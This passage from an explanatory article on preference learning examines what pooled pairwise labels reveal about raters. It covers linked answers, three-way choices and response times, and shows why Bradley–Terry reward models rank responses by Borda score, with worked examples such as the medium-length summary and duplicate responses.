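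Changes in one person's preferences during an experiment are harder to establish. Regenwetter and colleagues had 18 people make 800 choices each in a single session, with every pair of gambles appearing 20 times. They mixed in distractor questions to interfere with memory and randomised which gamble was on the left. Birnbaum compared every round of each person's answers with every other round. For 15 of the 18 people, answers from rounds further apart matched less often, which suggests that preferences drifted. Chance alone would produce this pattern in 15 or more people only 0.4% of the time.

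Cha and colleagues disagreed. They counted how often each person switched between successive showings of the same pair and compared this with the number expected from independent answers. Only 17 of their 540 tests (about 3%) were significant, no more than chance would produce. They also reported that two later tests by Birnbaum, one based on the same link between distance and agreement, didn't give the same results on the other two-thirds of the data, though Birnbaum disputes this.

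Counting switches detects slow drift poorly. If a person's chance of picking A slid steadily from 80% to 60% over 20 showings, the expected number of switches would fall by only about 0.1, from 8. Larger changes do seem to happen. Birnbaum describes people in other experiments who reversed all twenty of their choices between one block and another. If answers were independent, the chance of this for any two given blocks would be at most one in a million.

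The true-and-error equations apply equally to 100 people who each complete one block and to one person who completes 100. In a group, p is the share of people who truly prefer A, and the equations do not separate changes of mind from differences between people. To separate the two, a developer would have to ask each rater twice in one session and again weeks later. Suppose raters contradict themselves 18% of the time within a session and 26% of the time after a month, and contradict each other 42% of the time. Errors would then account for 18 percentage points of the disagreement, changes of mind for another 8, and lasting differences between raters for the remaining 16.

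## What other information about raters reveals

Developers rarely ask anyone the same question twice, but other records can partly substitute for exact repeats. A developer could note which answers came from the same person, ask raters to choose among three responses, or time each choice. The theorem of Saravanan and colleagues shows that anonymous labels on a single comparison determine only its win rate. The three methods above reveal more because they collect different data and make stronger assumptions about how people choose.

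### Two answers from the same person

Suppose raters compare the two goldfish poems and then two poems about a hamster, again one with couplets and one with a joke. Couplets win each comparison 70% of the time. If every rater is unsure and has a 70% chance of choosing couplets each time, 49% will choose them both times (0.7 × 0.7). If instead 70% of raters firmly prefer couplets, 70% will choose them both times. To distinguish these cases, the developer only has to know which answers came from the same person. Raters can't just repeat a remembered answer, because the second comparison uses different poems.

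Shirali and colleagues developed a general method that uses such pairs of answers to estimate how much the utility gap between two responses varies across raters. Their Proposition 5.2 shows that no M-estimator can do this reliably with anonymous labels, however many there are. M-estimators choose a model by minimising an average loss over the data, as reward modelling and DPO do. For example, a 50–50 split could come from a pool in which everyone has a gap of 0, or from one in which half the raters have a gap of 3 and half a gap of −3. The variance of the gaps is 0 in the first pool and 9 in the second.

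With linked answers, the developer can train a joint model, J. Each training example contains two comparisons by one person, and J learns the probability that a random rater picks one given response in the first comparison and another in the second. The developer then applies J to a comparison paired with itself. Let J₁ be the probability of picking A both times, and J₂ the probability of picking A and then B. Lemma 5.3 estimates

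variance of gaps ≈ (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / slope²

where the slope is that of the logistic function at the pool's average gap.

The numerator is persistent disagreement, the same quantity that exact repeats measure. A rater who picks A with probability p_i picks it twice with probability p_i², and picks A and then B with probability p_i(1 − p_i). Averaging over the pool gives

J₁ = average of p_i²

J₁ + J₂ = average of p_i = p̄

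so the numerator is the average of p_i² minus p̄², which is the variance of p_i.

Dividing by the squared slope converts this into a variance of utility gaps, but only approximately, because it treats the logistic curve as a straight line:

p_i ≈ σ(average gap) + slope × (rater i's gap − average gap)

The approximation works well for the couplet and joke lovers, whose gaps between poems a and b are 3 and 0, giving a variance of 2.30 when the true variance is 2.25. Its estimate is far too low when raters have strong and opposite preferences. If half have a gap of 5 and half a gap of −5, the formula gives 3.9 instead of 25, because probabilities level off near 0 and 1 while utilities keep growing.

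The slope also depends on the average gap, which anonymous labels don't reveal. Shirali and colleagues take it from the language model they are training. The couplet and joke lovers have an average gap of 1.5, but if that model had learned their pooled gap of 0.98 instead, the estimate would fall from 2.30 to 1.30.

J also has to use raters' answers to different questions to predict how they would answer an exact repeat. This is reasonable if the data contain many poems with and without rhymes. But a preference that affects only one comparison can't be detected from answers to the others, so J would misclassify it as noise. Shirali and colleagues tried J only as part of a corrected version of DPO, in a small simulation with 40 prompts and three types of rater.

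Linked answers are easy to collect, since the developer only has to keep a rater code that many companies presumably have already. It's better to link answers from different days. Two answers given minutes apart may agree because the rater was in the same mood.

### Choosing among three responses

A developer who can't tell which answers came from the same rater can ask each rater to pick the best of three responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, compare this with pairwise labels. They describe each response by its features, such as relevance and style, and each rater by the weights they give those features. A response's utility to a rater is the weighted sum of its features, and raters choose by Luce's rule, which for two responses is the Bradley–Terry model. The developer wants to know how the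 weights are distributed across the pool.

One pairwise label per rater isn't enough to determine the raters' weights. The proof uses a pool in which half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Whenever one half leans towards A, the other half leans equally towards B, so every comparison splits 50–50 whatever the weights are.

A third response breaks this symmetry. For example, the responses could be a very funny poem, a mildly funny one and a serious one, with joke scores of 1, 0 and −1. In a divided pool, half the raters give jokes a weight of 3 and the other half give them a weight of −3. In an indifferent pool, every rater gives them a weight of 0.

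| Choice | Indifferent pool | Divided pool |
|---|---|---|
| Either poem in any pair | 50% | 50% |
| Very funny poem, out of three | 33.3% | 47.6% |
| Mildly funny poem, out of three | 33.3% | 4.7% |
| Serious poem, out of three | 33.3% | 47.6% |

The general result comes from a 2012 paper by the economists Jeremy Fox, Kyoo il Kim, Stephen Ryan and Patrick Bajari, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to language models. With at least three options, one choice per person identifies the whole distribution of weights, whatever its shape. For this to hold, the features must vary freely in every direction around zero, the choice of responses to show must be unrelated to the rater's tastes, and extreme weights must be sufficiently rare. The result also assumes that utilities are weighted sums and that raters choose according to Luce's rule.

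Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated raters who had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and who each gave one label. They trained a set of models on the labels and checked how well the best model for each group predicted that group's preferences. Using three-way choices instead of pairwise labels raised accuracy from 52% and 55% to 58% for the two opposite groups, but lowered it from 65% to 63% for the third. Models trained on plentiful data with the groups known reached 76% and 77% for the opposite groups. So the benefit was small, and some of it may have come from the extra information in each label.

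Chidambaram and colleagues also say that any finite number of pairwise labels per rater is insufficient, but their proof covers only one label per rater. Two labels linked to the same rater are enough to distinguish the pools in their example. Suppose each rater compares the very funny poem with the mildly funny one, then the mildly funny one with the serious one. In the divided pool, 91% of raters pick the funnier poem both times or the more serious one both times, compared with 50% in the indifferent pool.

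### Who likes both?

A developer may also want to know whether people who like one response tend to like another, because this helps predict their next choice. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies this by modeling the utilities of all the responses as jointly normal, where each response has an average utility and the utilities of different responses can be correlated.

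Pairwise labels provably can't identify the correlations between the utilities of different responses. For three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of averages, variances and correlations produce the same win rates. With three responses, for example, there are three win rates but four unknowns, even after fixing the zero point and scale of utility. Choices among three responses provide enough information to identify all the averages and correlations.

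Suppose two rhyming poems and a joke poem are equally popular on average. If tastes for the three are unrelated and equally variable, each poem comes first for a third of raters. If each rater likes the two rhyming poems almost equally, the joke poem comes first for about half of raters and each rhyming poem for about a quarter. Every pair splits 50–50 in both cases.

Some of this works without assuming normal distributions. For any pool of raters with consistent rankings,

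share ranking a, b, c in that order = share preferring b to c − share choosing b out of all three

For three responses, pairwise and three-way labels together give the share of the pool that holds each ranking. They would separate the two pools described earlier, in which all the pairs split evenly but the compromise poem differed. With four responses, even choices from every possible set may not determine these shares. A pool split evenly between the rankings abcd and badc makes the same choices from every set as a pool split evenly between abdc and bacd. To tell such pools apart, the developer has to assume something about the form of people's utilities.

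Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that the number of labels needed grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, and that no method can do much better. However, the number of labels their guarantee requires is too large to be practical, because it includes a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is a lower bound on the share of the pool holding each possible ranking of any three responses. Since γ can't exceed one sixth, this factor is at least 4.7 billion billion.

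The gains on real data were modest. The researchers predicted people's preferences between two kinds of sushi from their rankings of four others. The model trained on three-way choices was right 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the same model trained on pairs and 66% for a simpler model with no correlations. For jokes and films, the three-way model did about as well as the simpler one. The correlations made more difference when the models were used to choose a menu of two kinds of sushi. The simpler model chose two kinds of tuna, while the three-way model chose tuna and sea urchin, which some people love and others dislike.

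One three-way choice per person still doesn't show whether each person's tastes are stable. A single rater who wants jokes on half of all days and seriousness on the other half could produce the same choices as a pool of raters divided between the two. Three-way choices also require raters to read a third response. Some developers already ask raters to compare more than two responses, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they collected rankings.

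### How long a choice takes

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate average utility from anonymous labels, even if each rater gives only one label.

They assume people choose according to the drift-diffusion model, which is widely used in psychology. A rater starts with no leaning, then gathers noisy impressions that push them towards one response or the other. On average, their leaning moves towards the better response at a speed v, equal to the utility gap. The rater chooses A when the leaning reaches a threshold b, and B when it reaches −b. The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), so without the response times this is the Bradley–Terry model.

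The average time to decide is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh(bv) is the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B. Suppose b is 1 and every rater is unsure, picking A 70% of the time. The average time is then 0.94 units. If instead 70% of raters have a gap v of 3 and the rest have a gap of −3, the win rate is still 70%, but the average time is 0.33 units.

To estimate the average gap, the developer counts each choice of A as positive and each choice of B as negative, and gives faster choices more weight. When b is 1, a choice that takes 0.25 units has a weight of 3.0, one that takes 0.5 units has 1.0, and one that takes a full unit has 0.16. Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected value of the average of these signed weights equals the average gap for any mixture of raters.

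Accounting for response times can reverse the ranking given by a misleading win rate. In the college-admissions example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, information about grants has a utility of 10 for 20% of users and −1 for everyone else, so its average utility is 1.2. Under the drift-diffusion model with b at 1, it wins only 30% of comparisons with a response that has a utility of zero. But the users who need the information take 0.1 units of time to decide on average, and the others take 0.76. Weighting the choices by speed recovers the average of 1.2.

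The developer doesn't know b but can estimate it from the fastest answers, because their frequency depends mainly on how far away the threshold is. If raters compare different pairs of responses, the developer can treat each signed weight as a noisy measurement of one rater's gap and use ordinary linear regression to estimate the average weight on each feature. If utilities are weighted sums of features, both estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows, though the estimate of b improves slowly.

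Earlier work also found that response times can replace some assumptions. *Time will tell* (2018), by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, shows how to use them to recover preferences from noisy choices without assuming a particular distribution for the noise. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), by Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, covers several models of decision-making besides drift-diffusion.

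Echenique and colleagues tested the new method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one up to a year later. The target was the average of preferences estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method's estimate pointed about 3.6 degrees away from the target, compared with about 6.5 degrees for a Bradley–Terry model that ignored the times. Both estimates are close to the target, and this was a simple problem with only two features.

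Decision times are harder to interpret when raters compare chatbot responses. Someone may spend a minute reading and two seconds deciding, and slow readers don't necessarily have weaker preferences. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for time spent on things other than deciding, but reading time varies with both the rater and the text. The method is likely to work better for quick judgments, such as comparisons of the short robot videos that Christiano and colleagues used.

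The assumption that everyone has the same threshold also affects the weights. If the developer uses a threshold of 1 but one hasty rater with a weak preference stops at 0.5, that rater will count about three times as much as they should. Someone who clicks without reading can get an even larger weight. Echenique and colleagues suggest adjustments for differing thresholds, but speed alone can't show whether a person cares a lot or is just in a hurry.

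Standard preference datasets don't include response times, although they would be very easy to record and are worth recording. For long responses, the times would need careful checking before anyone used them to measure utility.

### One or two questions each

A few answers per person can reveal a lot if the developer can choose the questions. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies a large pool of raters who each answer one or two questions. As in the work on three-way choices, utilities are weighted sums of features. But here every rater's vector of weights has the same magnitude, and the developer can find two responses that differ in any desired direction, such as more rhyme and slightly less humour.

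One pairwise label per rater is then enough to identify the average weights, and so the response with the highest average utility. Each answer can be drawn as an arrow pointing from the rejected response's features towards the chosen one's. If the developer compares responses that differ in random directions, any one rater's arrows would on average point in the direction of that rater's weights. Averaging the arrows over the pool and rescaling gives the average weights. With 4,096 features, a plausible number for a language model, a simple version of this calculation would need roughly 640,000 answers to get within 0.1 of the average.

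This seems to contradict the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't always reveal the order of average utilities. The fixed length explains much of the difference. Someone who cares ten times as much about everything as another person would give the same answers, and Ge and colleagues assume that people don't differ in this way. In the college-admissions example, if only the grant information varied, a student who badly needed it would count no more than one who was mildly annoyed by it. Everyone therefore has the same total influence on the average, which a developer may or may not want.

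With only one label per rater, we also can't tell how much utilities vary across the pool. Suppose half the raters in one pool love rhyme, half dislike it, and none care about jokes. In another pool, half love jokes, half dislike them, and none care about rhyme. Every comparison splits both pools 50–50, but a heavily rhyming poem would divide the first pool and leave the second indifferent.

Asking each person two questions solves the problem. In one comparison, poem A rhymes much more than poem B and is slightly funnier. In the other, poem C rhymes much more than poem D and is slightly less funny. Everyone in the rhyme pool picks both A and C or neither, and everyone in the joke pool picks exactly one of them. Ge and colleagues prove that two such answers from each person identify the entire distribution of weights. Their main analysis assumes raters never make mistakes, but they extend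 the results for two or more questions to Bradley–Terry noise.

A single graded answer can also distinguish the two pools. If the developer asks whether raters strongly prefer a rhyming poem to a similar one that doesn't rhyme, half the rhyme pool will say yes and nobody in the joke pool will. The proof requires everyone to mean the same thing by "strongly", and real raters probably don't. Still, many datasets already contain graded answers, so developers would only have to keep them.

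### Comparing the options

All of the results below assume unlimited data. The entries for exact repeats and an abstain option are included for comparison.

| Data | What it identifies | Main assumption | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | Persistent disagreement on that comparison | The second answer is independent of the first, given the rater | A second label, preferably after a delay |
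| Abstain option | How often raters have no preference | Raters abstain exactly when they have no preference | An extra button and fewer usable labels |
| Two linked answers to different questions | Persistent disagreement, and roughly the variance of utility gaps | Different questions reveal how raters would answer a repeat | A record linking the answers |
| One choice among three, with known features | The distribution of raters' weights | Weighted-sum utilities, Luce's rule and varied features | Reading a third response |
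| Choices among three, with normal utilities | Average utilities and their correlations | Utilities follow a joint normal distribution | Reading a third response, for many sets of three |
| Choice and response time | The average utility gap | Drift-diffusion model with one threshold for everyone | A timer, plus checks on reading time |
| One pairwise answer each, to varied questions | Average weights | Weighted-sum utilities, equal-length weights and questions in every direction | Designing the questions |
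| Two linked answers each, to varied questions | The distribution of weights | As for one answer each | A second label and a link |
| One graded answer each, to varied questions | The distribution of weights | As for one answer each, plus a shared meaning of "strongly" | Little, if raters already give grades |

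## What training on pooled labels optimises

Most developers collect none of these extra records. They pool anonymous labels, fit one reward model and train a language model to score well on it. If the labels come from a single Bradley–Terry rater, the reward model's scores estimate that rater's utilities. If they come from a pool with differing tastes, the scores needn't match anyone's utilities. Under idealised conditions, they rank the responses by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the others. Researchers disagree about whether developers should want this ranking, mainly because it can differ from the ranking by average utility.

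### Why the scores follow average win rates

Suppose a developer has a fixed list of responses to one prompt, compares every pair equally often and collects unlimited labels. The developer then knows every win rate p(y, z), the share of labels that prefer response y to response z. Suppose also that each response can have any score. The average loss on one pair is

−p(y, z) × ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(z, y) × ln σ(r(z) − r(y))

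and fitting minimises the sum over all pairs. To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to r(y). The slope of ln σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and p(z, y) is 1 − p(y, z), so the result simplifies to

slope = sum over the other responses z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)]

At the minimum this slope is zero for every response, which gives

sum over z of p(y, z) = sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Dividing both sides by the number of opponents gives y's Borda score on the left and the average win rate that the reward model predicts for y on the right. The fitted model therefore gets every average right, even if it predicts the wrong win rate for every pair. In the pool of couplet lovers and joke lovers, for example, poem a's actual win rates (72.6% and 95.3%) average 84%, and so do its predicted ones (76.5% and 91.4%).

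To compare two responses, add a tie between each response and itself, which adds ½ to both sides. The right side is now f(r(y)), where

f(t) = sum over all responses z of σ(t − r(z))

This is the same function for every response, and it increases with t because the logistic function does. So one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

If one response wins every comparison, no finite score is high enough, so developers can add a small penalty on large scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the observed average then equals the predicted average plus a small multiple of the score. This sum still increases with the score, so the scores still rank responses in Borda order.

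The central equation is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model. A 2009 paper by Lowell Anderson and colleagues comes closest to the modern statement. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF in 2023.

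### From the scores to the trained model

RLHF gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β), where π₀ is the starting model and r is the score. The ratio of this probability to the starting model's probability increases with the score, so ranking responses by that ratio gives the Borda order. Shirali and colleagues prove the same for DPO, whose implied scores are β times the logarithm of the ratio.

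A response with a higher Borda score can still be less common after training. Suppose the starting model writes goldfish poem A 1% of the time and poem B 99% of the time, and A has the usual 70% win rate. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of A by 7/3, so the model writes it only 2.3% of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 4,800, and A becomes 48 times as common as B.

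### Where the proof is idealised

Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, because one network produces them all. A change that improves one prediction may therefore worsen another. For example, suppose every rater ranks a 1,000-word response first, a 100-word response second and a 200-word response third. A reward model that could use only length would learn to add about 0.39 points per hundred words, because the two comparisons involving the longest response outweigh the third. It would then score the 200-word response above the 100-word one, even though every rater preferred the 100-word one.

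If each response's score can be set freely and every rater ranks consistently, a response that every rater prefers to another can't be scored below it, because its Borda score can't be lower. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that it can be scored lower under a broad family of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Large networks are far more flexible, but they still have to generalise from a few comparisons to many.

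The proof also assumes that all responses face the same opponents. A football team can have a better record than another because it plays in a weaker division. When opponents differ, the fitted scores adjust for opponent strength, so they may rank the responses differently from the raw averages.

### One rater's order and a pool's

For a single Bradley–Terry rater with utilities u, the win rate of y over z is σ(u(y) − u(z)). Setting r = u satisfies the equation for every response, so the fit recovers the rater's utilities up to a constant, and the Borda order matches the rater's own order.

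Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, describe this case in terms of probabilities. They suppose that a rater has an implicit distribution over responses, such as 70% for poem A and 30% for poem B, and chooses between any two in proportion to their probabilities, as Luce's rule says. The exponential of the fitted reward is then proportional to this distribution. Training the reward model amounts to estimating the distribution, and DPO produces a model proportional to

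π₀(y) × p*(y)^(1/β)

where p* is the rater's distribution.

This works less well for text of varying length, because any particular long sentence is improbable. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a rater using a language model trained only on long sentences. Under Luce's rule, the rater chose short sentences over long ones about 97% of the time. Its choices matched the text the model generated only after they corrected for length.

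In a pool, a response's Borda score is an average over raters:

Borda(y) = average over raters of (the chance that this rater prefers y to a random alternative)

Average utility replaces the chance in brackets with the rater's utility for y. Once a rater is almost certain to prefer y to everything else, a further increase in their utility for y barely raises that chance, but it still raises average utility. Borda scores therefore tend to give strong likes and dislikes less weight than average utility does. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can hurt a minority with a lot at stake, but that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

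The orders can differ even if the majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with three responses:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% |
| b | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

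Every rater who gives b a utility of 1 gets nothing from a. Response a beats each of the others 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time. The reward model ranks b first because its wide margin over c outweighs its narrow loss to a.

The pool can also consist of conflicting instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label half of Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and trained reward models on the labels. On 187 prompts designed to defeat safety training, the model trained on helpfulness labels scored a harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness labels 4%, and the one trained on both 25%. Pooling the labels produced this trade-off between helpfulness and safety without anyone having decided on it.

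Average utility is a common standard for judging these outcomes, partly because pairwise choices depend only on differences in utility. Adding 5 to all of one person's utilities changes none of their choices and raises every response's average equally, but it can change which response has the highest minimum or product of utilities. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages always rank responses the same way after such a shift, and equal weights treat everyone alike. They also say the choice of aggregation is a social question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

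### The medium-length summary

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a compromise wins despite having the lowest average utility. A third of raters love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. All of them choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

| Summary | Long-summary lovers | Short-summary lovers | Everyone else | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
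| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

When the medium summary meets the long one, the long-summary lovers choose it with probability σ(1 − 4), or 4.7%. Everyone else chooses it with probability σ(1 − 0), or 73.1%. Its win rate is

(0.047 + 0.731 + 0.731) / 3 = 0.503

By symmetry, the medium summary also beats the short one 50.3% of the time, and the short and long summaries tie. The medium summary has the highest Borda score, so the reward model ranks it first.

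Raters who prefer short summaries choose medium over long because medium gives them 1 point and long gives them none. Raters who prefer long summaries would lose 3 points if they got medium instead of long. But a 3-point gap influences the label only somewhat more than a 1-point gap, because raters already have a 73% chance of choosing the response they prefer when the gap is 1 point, and that chance can't exceed 100%.

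The reward model wrongly scores the medium summary above the other two, though by only 0.013 points. If the starting model wrote all three equally often and β were 0.1, training on this reward would make the medium summary 14% more common than each of the others. Training on average utility would instead make each of the others 28 times as common as the medium one.

Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency more neutrally, as favouring responses that are broadly acceptable over ones that divide people. The developer of a public health chatbot may want broad acceptability, but the developer of a joke-writing tool probably wants something else.

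Dumoulin and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations. In one, a rater who likes iced coffee and a rater who likes hot coffee compared cups at random temperatures, and the labels didn't record which rater had chosen. The model trained on these labels produced lukewarm temperatures, which neither rater liked.

A simpler version shows why lukewarm scores so well. Let temperature run from −10 to 10, with one rater's ideal at −2.5 and the other's at 2.5, and suppose each rater always picks the cup closer to their ideal. For both raters, a cup at 0 beats the cups on three-quarters of the scale, so its Borda score is 75%. A cup at 2.5 wins every time with one rater but only half the time with the other, so it also scores 75%, no higher than the lukewarm cup, even though it is one rater's ideal.

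Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one rater who preferred short sentences and another who preferred long ones, and drew one of the two at random to label each of about 33,000 comparisons. The trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model of either rater's taste did. When they replaced the pair with a single simulated rater who liked both short and long sentences, the same method did teach the model to write both.

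### Why anonymous labels can't reveal average utility

A different way of fitting the labels might seem to solve the problem. But two responses are enough to show that no method can always recover the order of average utilities. Suppose every rater always chooses the goldfish poem they prefer, and consider two pools:

| Pool | 70% of raters | 30% of raters | A's win rate | Average utility of A minus B |
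|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild minority | Prefer A by 1 | Prefer B by 1 | 70% | 0.4 |
| Strong minority | Prefer A by 1 | Prefer B by 5 | 70% | −0.8 |

Poem A has the higher average utility in the mild pool, and poem B has the higher average utility in the strong pool. In both pools, 70% of the labels favour A. Any method that uses only these labels must give the same answer for both pools, so it is wrong about one of them. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of the 70% more precise. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the same argument with a pool that splits evenly.

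These raters never change their answers. Noisy raters' answers do reveal something about how strong their preferences are, since a person with a mild preference flips more often. But when labels are anonymous, those flips can't be told apart from disagreement between raters. Suppose three-quarters of Bradley–Terry raters prefer A by 2.64, and the rest prefer B by 10. The first group picks A 93.3% of the time and the second almost never does, so the win rate is again 70%. Yet A's average utility is 0.52 lower than B's. The labels would look the same if everyone preferred A by 0.85.

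The error has no upper limit. Procaccia and colleagues compare a pool in which everyone prefers B by 0.69 with one that has two equally common types. In the second pool, one type prefers B by ln κ and the other has a gap of ln((κ + 4)/(2κ − 1)), where κ can be any large number. B wins two-thirds of the time in both pools. At κ = 1,000 the average gap in the second pool is 3.1, and it grows without limit as κ does, because raters who pick B 99.9% of the time can hardly pick it more often, however much their preference for B grows.

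Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to any continuous model of how preferences become choices, but Halpern and colleagues note an exception. If the chance of choosing A rose linearly with the utility gap, the win rate would determine the average gap, because averaging the chances would also average the gaps. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps. At a gap of 1 it gives 73%, while a straight line with the same slope at zero would give 75%. Pooled labels are therefore a reasonable guide to average utility when everyone's preferences are weak, but a poor one when some people have strong preferences.

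### What the labels do determine

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the labels without assuming that anyone follows the Bradley–Terry model. The labels determine only a win rate for each pair of responses that the developer compares. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model then looks for the scores whose predictions are closest to these win rates:

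loss = constant + average over compared pairs of KL(actual win rate ‖ predicted win rate)

up to a constant factor. For an actual win rate p and a predicted win rate q, the KL term is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero only when they match. Pairs that the developer compares more often count for more.

When no set of scores matches all the win rates, the developer's choice of pairs determines which predictions are wrong. In the couplet and joke pool, equal numbers of labels on all three pairs spread the error across all three predictions. If the developer never compares a with c, the fit matches the other two win rates exactly but predicts 87.6% instead of 95.3% for a against c.

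Pukdee and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that more data doesn't remove this kind of error. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry win rates so that no scores could match them, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. With 131,000 labels, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting scores in both versions, but the predicted win rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points in the altered version and 2.8 in the original.

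They also show that a Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly when the chosen response is drawn from one source and the rejected response is drawn independently from another. The score of a response is then the log of how many times likelier the first source is to produce it than the second. Suppose a strong model rhymes in 60% of its poems and a weak model in 20%, and a developer always marks the strong model's poem as chosen. Among pairs in which only one poem rhymes, the rhyming poem is chosen 86% of the time, and the fitted gap in score between rhyming and non-rhyming poems is 1.8. Nobody has expressed a preference about rhyme, so a perfect fit can come from the way a developer builds the dataset. If the developer instead makes each chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two aren't independent, and the model may fit badly.

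With limited data, the choice of comparisons also affects how well a reward model generalises. Pukdee and colleagues trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time, compared with 78% for the one trained on SHP, another general dataset, and 74% and 75% for the two trained on safety-focused datasets. The safety datasets contained fewer of the contrasts that mattered in the test, though four datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

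### Changing the winner by changing the opponents

A response's Borda score depends on which responses it is compared with, so a developer can change the ranking by changing the comparisons, even if the raters' preferences stay the same. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses. Half the raters value them at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half at 3, 9 and 4. The average utilities are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response has the highest average utility.

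The second response beats the first, 50.2% to 49.8%, but the first beats the third 57.5% of the time, while the second beats it only 52.0% of the time. If the third response makes up 2% of the responses drawn for comparison, and the other two are equally common, the reward model ranks the second response first. At 4%, it ranks the first response first. More labels wouldn't change this, because both results already assume unlimited data. The margins in this example are tiny, but Shirali and colleagues also found rankings that depended on sampling when they applied the method to real survey questions.

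Noisier raters would improve the result in this example. With equal sampling, the reward model wrongly scores the first response higher. If every rater's choices became noisier, as though all their utility gaps were halved, it would correctly score the second higher. At the original noise level, a rater with a gap of 6 chooses almost exactly like one with a gap of 5. More noise moves the gaps to a part of the logistic curve where choice probabilities depend more on the size of the gap.

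Near-duplicates change the mix of opponents too. Procaccia and colleagues describe a pool in which a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. They then add an exact copy of c:

| Response | Borda score with a, b and c | Borda score with a second copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 54% | 51% |
| b | 50% | 55% |
| c | 46% | 47% |

The copy is another opponent that b usually beats and a usually loses to. So b overtakes a, although nobody's opinion of either has changed.

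Language models often produce near-duplicates, giving the same answer in slightly different words. Which responses win therefore depends partly on the model that writes them. If the model's most common answer to a question appears in half the comparisons, the Borda score mostly measures how well other answers do against that one.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrated this by having GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater with different interests in food, art and romance. A standard reward model gave romantic descriptions the highest average score, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions of art scored highest on average. They designed the datasets to show the problem and say the results don't measure how common it is in practice.

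Their remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others. If c has an exact copy, c and the copy each get half of c's original weight, which restores the original order. To handle near-duplicates, they set each response's weight to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. In the Paris test, this kept the average scores for the three topics roughly the same. The developer still has to decide what counts as a possible response and how to measure closeness, and both choices affect the weights.

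### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several labels on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. With enough raters, every win rate above 50% becomes 100% and every win rate below 50% becomes 0%. A response's average win rate is then the share of opponents it beats in a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that ranking responses this way is the Copeland rule. With only a few raters per pair, the result lies between Borda and Copeland.

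Copeland and Borda can disagree. In the example where a had an average utility of 6, Copeland ranks a first because it beat both other responses with 60% of the vote, while Borda ranks b first. Copeland matches average utility there, but it can also make things worse. The medium-length summary beats each of the others with 50.3% of the vote. If each label is the majority vote of enough raters, that summary wins every comparison, and the reward model's tiny preference for it grows until the penalty on scores stops it.

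Duplicates can also change the result under Copeland. In the pool where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each response wins one contest and all three tie. Adding a second copy of c gives b two wins, so b comes first.

A developer who has the win rates can apply either rule without collecting more labels. Some other voting rules, such as one that counts first choices, need more than pairwise labels. The two pools described earlier with different compromise poems, for instance, have identical win rates but different first choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points for each position in a ranking, only Borda and rules equivalent to it can work from win rates alone.

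### Why raters might misreport

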